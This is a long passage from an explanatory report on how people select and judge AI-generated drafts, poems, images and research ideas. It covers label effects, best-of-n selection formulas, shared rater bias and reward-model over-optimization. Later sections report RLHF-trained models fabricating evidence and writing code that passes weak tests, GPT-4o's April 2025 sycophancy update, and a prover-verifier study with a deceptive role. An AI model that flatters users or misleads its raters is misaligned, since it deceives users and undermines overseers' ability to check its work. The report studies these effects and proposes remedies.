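Readers who aren't told who produced the work may still form a suspicion, as GDPval's graders sometimes could, and that suspicion can affect their judgment as a label would. Researchers can check for this by asking readers who they thought the author was, but they should ask only at the end, because the question makes people think about AI. Haverals and Martin avoided the problem by never mentioning AI to the people in their blind condition.

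### Is the label effect a prejudice?

It is debatable whether the label effect is plain prejudice. The words are identical, and only the reader's belief about who wrote them has changed. But readers may have good reason to care who wrote a story, just as someone who receives a condolence letter cares whether a friend wrote it.

One of Queneau's exercises gives some support to the charge of prejudice, at least for models. It is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case *e*. The published translation never uses the letter and GPT-4's version uses it nine times, so the translation follows the rule better, and an interest in the author can't justify judging otherwise. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with true labels and 64% with swapped ones, and some praised it for leaving out every *e*.

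People chose the faulty version 39% of the time with true labels, but only 18% with swapped labels that attributed it to a person. Only about 30 people saw it in each condition, so the fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that they excused errors they thought a person had made. The label affected choices most in open-ended styles, such as a version written around the sense of touch. People may use the author's name as a clue to quality, much as they use length, though such a clue helps less once they have the whole text.

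Readers may have good reason to care who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin cite an experiment in which readers saw the same metaphors credited either to a famous poet or to a computer program. Readers found the metaphors more meaningful and interpreted them more richly when they were credited to the poet. If people look harder for meaning when they think somebody intended it, they may get more out of the text. A lower rating for an AI story would then accurately reflect a less rewarding experience.

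Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that readers were less absorbed in contemporary fiction when told that AI had written it. The effect was weaker for science fiction. A general dislike of AI should lower ratings in both genres, whereas an interest in the author's experience might matter more for stories about ordinary life. But the two experiments can't rule out that science fiction readers are friendlier to AI or find an AI author fitting for the genre.

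Whether it is a mistake to let an author label affect a judgment depends largely on the question. The author is irrelevant to whether a passage avoids the letter *e*, and a reader who learned that a label had changed their answer would presumably want to correct it. When readers rate how absorbing a story was, the label is part of what produced the experience they are rating. When they choose a book to buy, they need no more justification for preferring human authors than for preferring crime novels, but they can only act on that preference if the labels are true. Someone who enjoyed a ChatGPT story because they thought a person had lived through something like it has a fair complaint when they find out.

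Researchers who want to compare the writing itself should hide who wrote each text, while a publisher who wants to know how readers will receive a book should name its author. Authorship matters less when a user picks one of four drafts from the same chatbot, because the label can lower the user's opinion of every draft but gives no reason to prefer one over another. It can influence the choice if one of the options is the user's own draft or a colleague's.

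## How well do people pick the best of several options?

A user who asks a chatbot for four drafts and keeps one is doing best-of-n selection, which means producing n options and keeping the one a judge scores highest. The judge can be the user, a panel of raters or a program. The benefit over taking the first draft depends on how many drafts there are, how much they differ in quality, and how well the judge can recognize the better ones.

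### The gain from choosing

Suppose the quality of the options follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The judge gives each option a score, which equals its true quality plus an error. The errors also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, and are unrelated to quality. Judge accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between the scores and true quality:

ρ = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

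A judge who makes no errors has a ρ of 1, and ρ falls towards 0 as the errors grow.

The highest of n scores lies, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For four options, m(n) is 1.03. But an option with a high score usually owes some of it to a lucky error. If its score is one standard deviation above the mean, its expected quality is only ρ standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore

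expected gain = ρ × σ × m(n)

| Options | m(n) | Gain with ρ = 1 | Gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56σ | 0.28σ |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85σ | 0.42σ |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03σ | 0.51σ |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.42σ | 0.71σ |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.77σ | 0.88σ |

A judge with a ρ of 0.5 who chooses among 16 options does about as well as a perfect judge who chooses among three. Going from one option to four improves the choice more than going from four to 16.

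An accuracy of 0.5 is realistic for at least one task. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students' ten-minute verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with the programs' true quality. But those programs solved different problems, and several programs for the same problem may be harder to tell apart.

Options for the same request often resemble each other, which reduces the gain. If σ halves and the judge's errors stay the same size, there is less quality to gain and ρ falls, from 0.5 to 0.28 in this example. Together, these changes cut the gain to just over a quarter of what it was. A user may therefore do better by asking for four different approaches than for 16 versions of the same one, provided the unusual approaches aren't much worse on average.

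The formula doesn't fit answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. If the system's mistakes are independent and the reviewer picks an accepted answer whenever there is one, the pick is right 87% of the time with two options and 89% with four. Adding more options never raises this above 89%, because the reviewer can't distinguish the wrong answers they accept from the right ones.

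### How many options are worth reading?

Reading takes time, so more options are not always better. Suppose that reading a draft takes one minute, and that a draft one standard deviation better saves 20 minutes of editing. Each option then costs 0.05σ to read, and

net gain = ρσm(n) − 0.05σn

| Options | Net gain with ρ = 0.5 | Net gain with ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18σ | 0.46σ |
| 4 | 0.31σ | 0.83σ |
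| 6 | 0.33σ | 0.97σ |
| 8 | 0.31σ | 1.02σ |
| 10 | 0.27σ | 1.04σ |
| 16 | 0.08σ | 0.97σ |

The weaker judge does best reading about 6 drafts, and the perfect judge about 10. Better judges should read more drafts because they gain more from each one. The weaker judge does nearly as well with 4 or 8 drafts as with 6, but loses almost all the benefit by reading all 16.

If each draft takes six minutes to judge, reading another must add more than 0.3σ to be worthwhile. A second draft would add only 0.28σ for the weaker judge, who therefore shouldn't read it. Comparing long professional documents can be even less worthwhile. In GDPval, a review took more than a quarter as long as the task, so four separate reviews would take longer than doing the work.

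People can also read faster and less carefully. Suppose a user's accuracy is 0.7 when reading carefully and 0.4 when skimming. Picking from four carefully read drafts gives a gain of 0.72σ, and picking from 16 skimmed drafts gives 0.71σ. If both take the same time, they work about equally well.

Readers can choose from a much larger pool when they share the work of judging it. Youngblood and colleagues report that new releases on Amazon roughly tripled as the share written with AI assistance rose from almost none in 2022 to more than half in 2025. Average quality fell, but there were more moderately good books, and the estimated value that readers got beyond what they paid rose by about 7%. Readers can benefit without reading every new book because they can rely largely on reviews and sales figures to find good ones.

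### Errors that raters share

Averaging several raters' scores, like taking a majority vote, reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose the raters' individual noise has standard deviation ν, and a bias they all share, such as a liking for confident wording, has standard deviation β across the options. The average score of k raters then has an accuracy of

ρ = σ / √(σ² + β² + ν²/k)

The table compares two cases in which a single rater has an accuracy of 0.5.

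| Raters | No shared bias | Shared bias that varies as much as quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Choosing the top-scoring option also selects for whatever the raters are biased towards. For each point of quality gained, the winner gains β²/σ² points of undeserved score, where β and σ are the standard deviations of bias and quality across the options. The two gains are equal if bias varies as much as quality, but the undeserved gain is four times as large if bias varies twice as much. Adding raters or options doesn't change this ratio. It matters even more when developers train a system on such choices, because training repeats the selection many times.

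The calculation assumes that the bias is unrelated to quality. If assertive texts contain more errors, as they seem to have done in Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who like an assertive tone will gain less quality from choosing than the formula predicts.

Agreement between judges is poor evidence of accuracy when they share a bias. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested this with AI models as judges. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can read images, picked the best of three or four AI-generated pictures for each of 300 requests involving a particular culture, such as a Chilean family lunch. Seo then looked up people's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well each picture matched the request.

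Random picks would have averaged 0.730, and the top-rated pictures averaged 0.929. Qwen's picks averaged 0.770, so they achieved about a fifth of the possible gain over random picks, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2. Qwen's real accuracy was probably somewhat higher, because each picture had only about three human ratings. The top-rated picture in each set was therefore rated highest partly by luck, and the real possible gain was smaller than the measured one.

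Qwen picked the first picture 49% of the time, compared with the 28% expected by chance. A second small model, SmolVLM2, picked one of the first two pictures 93% of the time. On the 59 requests where both models chose the same picture, their picks were 0.06 points worse than random.

Seo also showed Qwen every set in three orders. On the 121 requests where Qwen picked the same picture each time, it beat random choice by 0.141 points. Taking its most frequent pick across the three orders raised its gain over random choice on all requests from 0.039 to 0.065 points. Shuffling works because a picture's position has nothing to do with its content. It's harder to vary how confident a text sounds without changing what it claims.

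### People picking AI poems

Experiments with poetry show what human selection can add, although the best-known ones used models that are now very old. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the first two lines of poems by professional poets and had it write several continuations of each. Some readers saw the continuation that the two researchers agreed was best, while others saw one drawn at random from the same outputs.

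In each of ten rounds, 384 readers chose between a poem by GPT-2 and a professional poet's poem with the same opening. A separate group of 185 people could earn money by identifying which poem a person had written.

| Average per ten rounds | Researchers' pick | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Readers preferred the human poem | 6.23 | 6.69 |
| Readers identified the human poem | 5.37 | 6.55 |

When the researchers picked GPT-2's poems instead of drawing them at random, its share of wins rose from 33% to 38%. That is a gain of 0.20 in Bradley-Terry log-odds, or about 35 Elo points, slightly less than an answer on Arena gains from one standard deviation of extra length. The effect on recognition was larger. People could identify the human poem when GPT-2's was drawn at random, but did no better than chance when the researchers had picked it. Perhaps the researchers mainly removed poems with obvious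 faults, such as nonsensical lines. That would make it harder to tell that a machine wrote the remaining poems, but wouldn't make them as good as Angelou's.

Hitsuwari, Ueda and colleagues ran a similar test with haiku from an AI system developed at Hokkaido University. Kyoto University's *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022) reports that 385 people rated the beauty of 20 haiku from a published anthology, 20 random AI haiku and 20 AI haiku that three other people had rated highly. Participants rated the selected AI haiku the most beautiful and the random ones as beautiful as the human ones. They couldn't tell which haiku were by people.

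The three selectors were amateurs, like most of the 385 raters, so they may have picked haiku that suit amateur taste. If the haiku were for a literary prize, the selectors and raters would share a bias. The researchers say that poets might judge quite differently.

Both experiments compared AI poems with human poems that had already been selected, since poets discard drafts and editors choose what to publish. This puts a random AI poem at a disadvantage, which choosing from several AI poems partly removes. To compare writers fairly, researchers could give a poet and a model the same number of attempts and have the same editor choose from each set.

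Poems by newer models no longer seem to need human selection to pass as human work. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers judged poems by established poets and by a model that the researchers had developed into a "digital poet" in a workshop. Each reader saw three randomly drawn poems of each kind. Readers took the model's poems for human 52% of the time and the poets' poems 54%. Selection may still make such poems more enjoyable, which this test didn't measure.

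### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

People often choose among plans rather than finished work, before anyone knows how well the plans will work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed research ideas from proposal to finished project. The ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Experts had written some, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the rest. Other experts had rated all of them as proposals in an earlier study.

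The team then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from people, to researchers within their preferred topics. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Fifty-eight experts who didn't know where the ideas came from reviewed the results, with four or five reviewers per project.

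| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures when they were judged as proposals. They scored lower on all four as finished projects, although with only 43 ideas this difference could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, because that difference was significant on every measure. Someone who had used the proposal scores to decide whether to fund AI or human ideas would have picked the AI ideas and probably gained nothing.

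Choosing among ideas from the same source might not have worked much better. Overall scores before and after the projects were carried out correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. At a correlation of 0.16, choosing the highest-scored of ten human ideas would gain only about a quarter of a standard deviation over choosing at random. But these correlations are very uncertain. With 24 AI ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.32. The reviews of the finished projects are also noisy, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The experts may therefore have had some ability to spot good proposals, even though this study was too small to detect it.

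The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting the paper would be if it did. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first group had hardly mentioned.

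Some AI proposals also included steps that were impractical or impossible. One relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and six others included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save money and time. One reviewer had been excited about an idea largely because it included such a study, with native speakers of several languages. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the results, so the replacements explain only a small part of the gap.

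This looks like a shared bias, because the fall shows up in the averages of many reviewers, where individual overratings and underratings would tend to cancel out. Poorer work on the AI ideas seems a less likely explanation. Researchers spent less time carrying them out (94 hours on average, compared with 113 for human ideas), but reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

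Models have improved a great deal since then, and prompting experiments are a narrow and unusually cheap kind of research. But judging will still be difficult if newer models also write proposals that look better than their results. One remedy is to run a small pilot of the two or three best-looking ideas before choosing, which costs more per option but should give a much higher ρ.

### Do people choose the middle one?

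People may also favor an option because of what else is on the screen. Image generators often show several pictures in a grid, and *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026) tests whether this layout leads people to choose the most average picture.

They placed posters on a scale from −3 (very plain) to +3 (very busy), with 0 in the middle. For each of eight themes, they made two sets of eight posters:

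- The varied set had posters at −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, +1, +2 and +3.
- The similar set had two posters at −1, four at 0 and two at +1.

Fifty people picked their favourite poster from each set, with the posters in random positions. They chose one of two central posters in 56% of varied sets and 34% of similar sets. When they had to pick the poster that best represented the set's style, they chose a central one in 66% of varied sets and 38% of similar sets. Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety makes people favour central posters.

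The gap between 56% in the varied sets and 34% in the similar sets can't show an effect of variety, because the two kinds of set are too different. The similar sets held four posters at the centre, but the researchers counted only two of them. If the other two were equally popular, people chose a central poster in about 68% of similar sets, more than in the varied ones. Random choice would give 50%, since half the posters in a similar set were central.

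The result for varied sets is more informative on its own. Two of the eight posters were central, and people chose them more than twice as often as chance would predict. But people may have just liked moderately busy posters better than bare or crowded ones. To test this, researchers could show the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. If people chose it less often at the edge, the surrounding options would be responsible. If they chose it equally often in both sets, they would just like the poster.

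Chen and Jiao also made the posters by hand to control how much they varied. Pictures from a real generator differ in quality as well as style, so people might choose a clearly better picture at the edge of the range despite any tendency to prefer the middle.

Data from Artbreeder, a site where users remix AI-generated images, also suggest that people choose cautiously. Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of 130,882 chains of remixes. Users tended to build on simpler and less novel images, although more novel ones led to more popular remixes. These users weren't choosing from a fixed grid, and some may have picked simple images because they are easier to alter. Still, they seem to have passed over options that other users would have liked more. This will matter when many people on a team choose from similar AI options.

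### Number, order and layout

Choice overload occurs when people choose worse, or give up, because they have too many options. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested for it in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* using AI-generated drone designs. They simulated each design's performance, so every set had a known best option. The 156 participants, all students, chose from sets of 2, 8 and 16 designs. Participants were less accurate with larger sets, and the researchers concluded that large sets overwhelm people.

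Lower accuracy with more options doesn't alone show overload. Someone who guesses finds the best of two designs half the time and the best of 16 only 6% of the time. A judge with a ρ of 0.5 picks the better of two options 67% of the time and will find the best of 16 much less often, yet the average quality of this judge's picks rises from 0.28σ to 0.88σ above a random pick. Overload would mean that ρ falls as options are added, and it would do harm only if ρ fell so far that the chosen designs got worse. Each set size was also paired with a different design problem, and some problems may have been harder than others.

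Participants chose most accurately when they saw only performance figures for each drone design, and adding a picture made them less accurate. They liked drones that looked conventional and symmetrical, so the pictures may have introduced a bias that most of them shared. But the simulation that supplied the figures also determined which design counted as best, so a picture could add little useful information. An engineer who rejected the top-scoring drone because it looked awkward to store would be counted as wrong.

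Having more options can help when people are still exploring. *Opal* (2022) tested a tool of the same name that helps people illustrate news articles with an image generator. People who used it found more than twice as many usable images as people without it, partly because they saw more images. But too many prompt suggestions added to their mental effort and left them unable to choose. The study counted usable images, so it doesn't show that people made a better final pick.

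People appear to be less sensitive to order than some AI models. People's verdicts rarely changed when Watts and colleagues swapped the two answers, while Qwen changed its choice on 60% of Seo's requests when the order changed. However, the tasks were different, and Qwen had more options and more chances to change its choice. Newer or larger models can still be sensitive to order. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen showed almost no position bias in Seo's test, but *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second of two answers more than 60% of the time, even though their order was random.

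Some human voters on Arena also favoured the answer on the left. This kind of bias adds risk to a common recommendation. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises showing only a few options and putting the likeliest one first, perhaps already selected. That saves time when the system's ranking is good, but when the ranking is poor, users who favour the first option will also tend to accept the system's mistakes, and their choices will reinforce the ranking if the system learns from them. Developers can check for this by showing a small share of users the options in random order.

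*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) recommends highlighting the differences between similar outputs, as one tool does for alternative translations of a program. Such a display could mark where the user's four drafts contradict each other, so that the user checks those claims first. This should raise accuracy and reduce the effort of reading. It won't help with a mistake that all four drafts share, and it might make the mistake harder to notice by leaving it unmarked.

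## What happens when a system is trained to win people's approval?

A user may pick the wrong draft once because they like confident wording. If a developer trains a model on many such choices, the training changes the answers everyone gets, and each new round starts with the model from the previous round.

In an invented example, half of a model's answers are assertive and half are correct, and the two qualities are unrelated. Raters prefer assertive answers by about 55 to 45, a margin too small to notice in a single comparison, so each round of training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by 1.2. They also prefer correct answers but often can't tell which ones are correct, so each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.02. After 20 rounds, 97% of the answers are assertive and 60% are correct. Hiring more raters won't fix this if they all share the preference, just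 as it doesn't help when raters choose among finished options.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Over-optimization begins when further training still raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality that the score is meant to predict. Measuring this with human raters would take an enormous number of judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used them to improve a language model's answers by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection.

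The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial benefit of selecting, β is how quickly that benefit wears off, and d is how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

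| Options | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, searching through 60,000 options produces an answer about as good as the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 options, then tested it on as many as 60,000.

The simpler formula for choosing among drafts assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality. Under those assumptions, more selection always helps at least a little, so the formula never predicts a decline. The reward models' errors must therefore not have fit those assumptions among the highest-scoring answers. One likely reason is that a search through thousands of answers turns up strange ones, unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

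Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results, although a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and worked out how much the extra comparisons are worth:

gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by roughly 41%, and doubling the gain would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow only as fast as ln M, because training harder than that risks over-optimization.

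Both experiments used a model in place of human raters. The results therefore describe only the gap between predicted and actual approval, and don't cover wrong answers that people approve of.

### More approval, no more correct answers

To study such wrong answers, Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In the programming experiment, ten students judged answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. The second experiment used reading questions and another model of that size, Llama 2. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, and the model picked one and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right.

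The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned either from people's verdicts on similar arguments or from Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
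|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, readers ended up wrong more than half the time. They accepted many more wrong answers, but approval rose by only 6 points, so they probably rejected more right answers too.

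Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. The students spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase was also widespread, with error rates rising for nine of the ten students and for more than 70% of the readers in both reading experiments.

Raters' comments on individual answers suggest that RLHF made the reading model's errors harder to notice. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained version's looked like real evidence. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason for agreeing. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to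 catch. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their errors of reasoning were subtler.

The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the students thought of. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's programs also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so students who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. Many students first looked for common errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer of those.

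A model doesn't need to intend any of this. Training rewarded programs that passed simple tests, and raters happened to use simple tests too.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs automatically from the model's internal activity. The method they adapted had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

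### Was the setup to blame?

Raters had three minutes with a passage that most people would need about fifteen minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. This makes the experiment a poor guide to careful review, though many chatbot users don't open the source at all. Wen and colleagues didn't test other time limits or compare raters of different skill.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code, which cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens during training. They had GPT-4o compare the full and cut versions, and in 86% to 88% of cases it judged that the cut version no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and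 colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to answer almost every question with the same letter, A or B.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 because it can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

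Wen's group replied that they left the information out deliberately, because human judges often can't check everything either. But the paper doesn't mention the missing information and presents the setup as standard RLHF, which is a hard description to defend when the model usually has no way to find the right answer. The reading experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that training on approval produces more persuasive arguments when neither the model nor its judge can see the evidence.

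Chandna and colleagues didn't have people judge the answers from the rerun, so the 28% that were still wrong could be more convincing than before. Even so, users would probably be better off. Wrong answers had been about as common as right ones, and in the rerun there was about one for every 2.6 right ones. If readers' false positive rate had risen by half, as it did with the reward model based on Arena votes, and they had accepted right answers as often as before, wrong answers would still make up a smaller share of the answers they accepted.

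The programming result is harder to dismiss because the reward didn't depend on a judge reading the problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the tests ran either way. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, and Llama 3.1 is also a 2024 model, so their work can't show how today's much larger models would behave. Those models solve many more of the problems correctly, which leaves fewer errors for raters to miss, but the remaining errors may be harder to find.

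Both sides agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial products that learned from their users' ratings, which they distinguish from the ratings of paid annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw one such update to ChatGPT within days. The new version of GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

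OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, as experiments on flattering advice also suggest, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

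OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company published no test of a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. So we can't say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The reasons the checks failed are clearer. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release, and the results of its other automatic tests looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it. These measures are very close to the user feedback that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well on a test based on their ratings.

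Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user results, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a launch even when user tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change may reduce flattery that users soon tire of. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were more willing to return to a flattering model, so training for long-term satisfaction could still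 reward flattery.

### Testing many models and publishing one

A company can also select for approval without training on it, by entering several versions of a model on a voting site and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 private models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and that Google had ten between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

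Choosing the model version that scores best with voters is best-of-n selection with whole models as the options. The chosen version may score higher because it was lucky in its votes or because voters really prefer it.

To show how luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, and publishing only the higher score would be misleading. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference between them.

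The size of the effect is disputed. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raised it by about 50. The expected maximum of n draws, m(n), is 1.54 standard deviations for ten and 1.87 for 20, so these results would correspond to standard deviations between versions of about 65 and 27 points. The estimated effect depends almost entirely on this assumed spread. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the same objection and puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

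LMArena's figure seems reasonable as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes in even matches, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. That is enough to gain several places where models have similar scores, and four models did rank between Cohere's identical copies. But votes cast after the best-scoring version is chosen aren't skewed towards it, so the bias shrinks as they come in.

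If one version is ahead because its answers are longer and more cheerful, more votes won't remove that advantage, since the next thousand voters will probably like those qualities too. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the site's operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers match the preferences of millions of people. That is right for a ranking of what voters like, but a buyer who reads the ranking as a measure of capability could be misled, because voters can't easily check whether answers are correct.

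Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of requests resembling Arena's, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a machine judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. But it suggests that a model can get much better at one kind of request and style without improving generally.

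The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. The researchers describe it as an undisclosed privilege for a few large companies, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, but Arena has done neither. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions and get the results privately. If they release a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores, but companies can still pick whichever version voters like best.

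### Rewarding something better than approval

The most direct remedy is to reward correctness. Wen and colleagues tried this by training their models again with rewards for correct answers to the reading questions and for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards. Students also became better at matching their confidence to whether a program was right.

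The original programming reward came from tests too, but only from the two easiest. A reward from tests can therefore cause the same problem as a reward from people if the tests are weak. Weak tests are still common, as Yu and colleagues found when they strengthened those in SWE-bench Verified. A developer who trains on tests like these will sometimes reward wrong code, and the model may learn to produce more of the wrong code that passes.

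Rewards based on tests also don't improve the explanation that comes with an answer, and a correct answer is less useful if readers can't tell it is correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only the right choice on the reading questions, the system's arguments were generally unconvincing, and many readers said they were unsure.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to solve school-level maths problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. The small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model was rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in another for wrong solutions that it accepted. They trained the two models in turns, so the small model was repeatedly exposed to new kinds of deception.

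As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging solutions the model wrote in the honest role and worse at judging those it wrote in the deceptive role. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to check. However, the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method also needs problems with known answers, at least during training, and it is unclear how well a method tested on school maths would work for a long report.

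For work without known answers, developers can use raters who know more or have longer to check. Professional translators find many errors that ordinary annotators miss, so their ratings should make a better training signal, but this doesn't prove that a model trained on them will mislead people less. Training could favour the errors that experts miss. Expertise also may not help with every task, since experienced programmers were no better than others at spotting faulty assertions. To test whether expert ratings help, researchers could train one copy of a model on expert ratings and another on ordinary ratings, then have a third group with much more time check both copies' answers.

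Raters and reward models also need access to the evidence. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose far more when the models had access to the whole passage than when they didn't. For tasks with no answer key, developers can give the reward model the documents, data or code behind an answer, though the model must still be able to use them.

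## Can AI assistance make people better judges?

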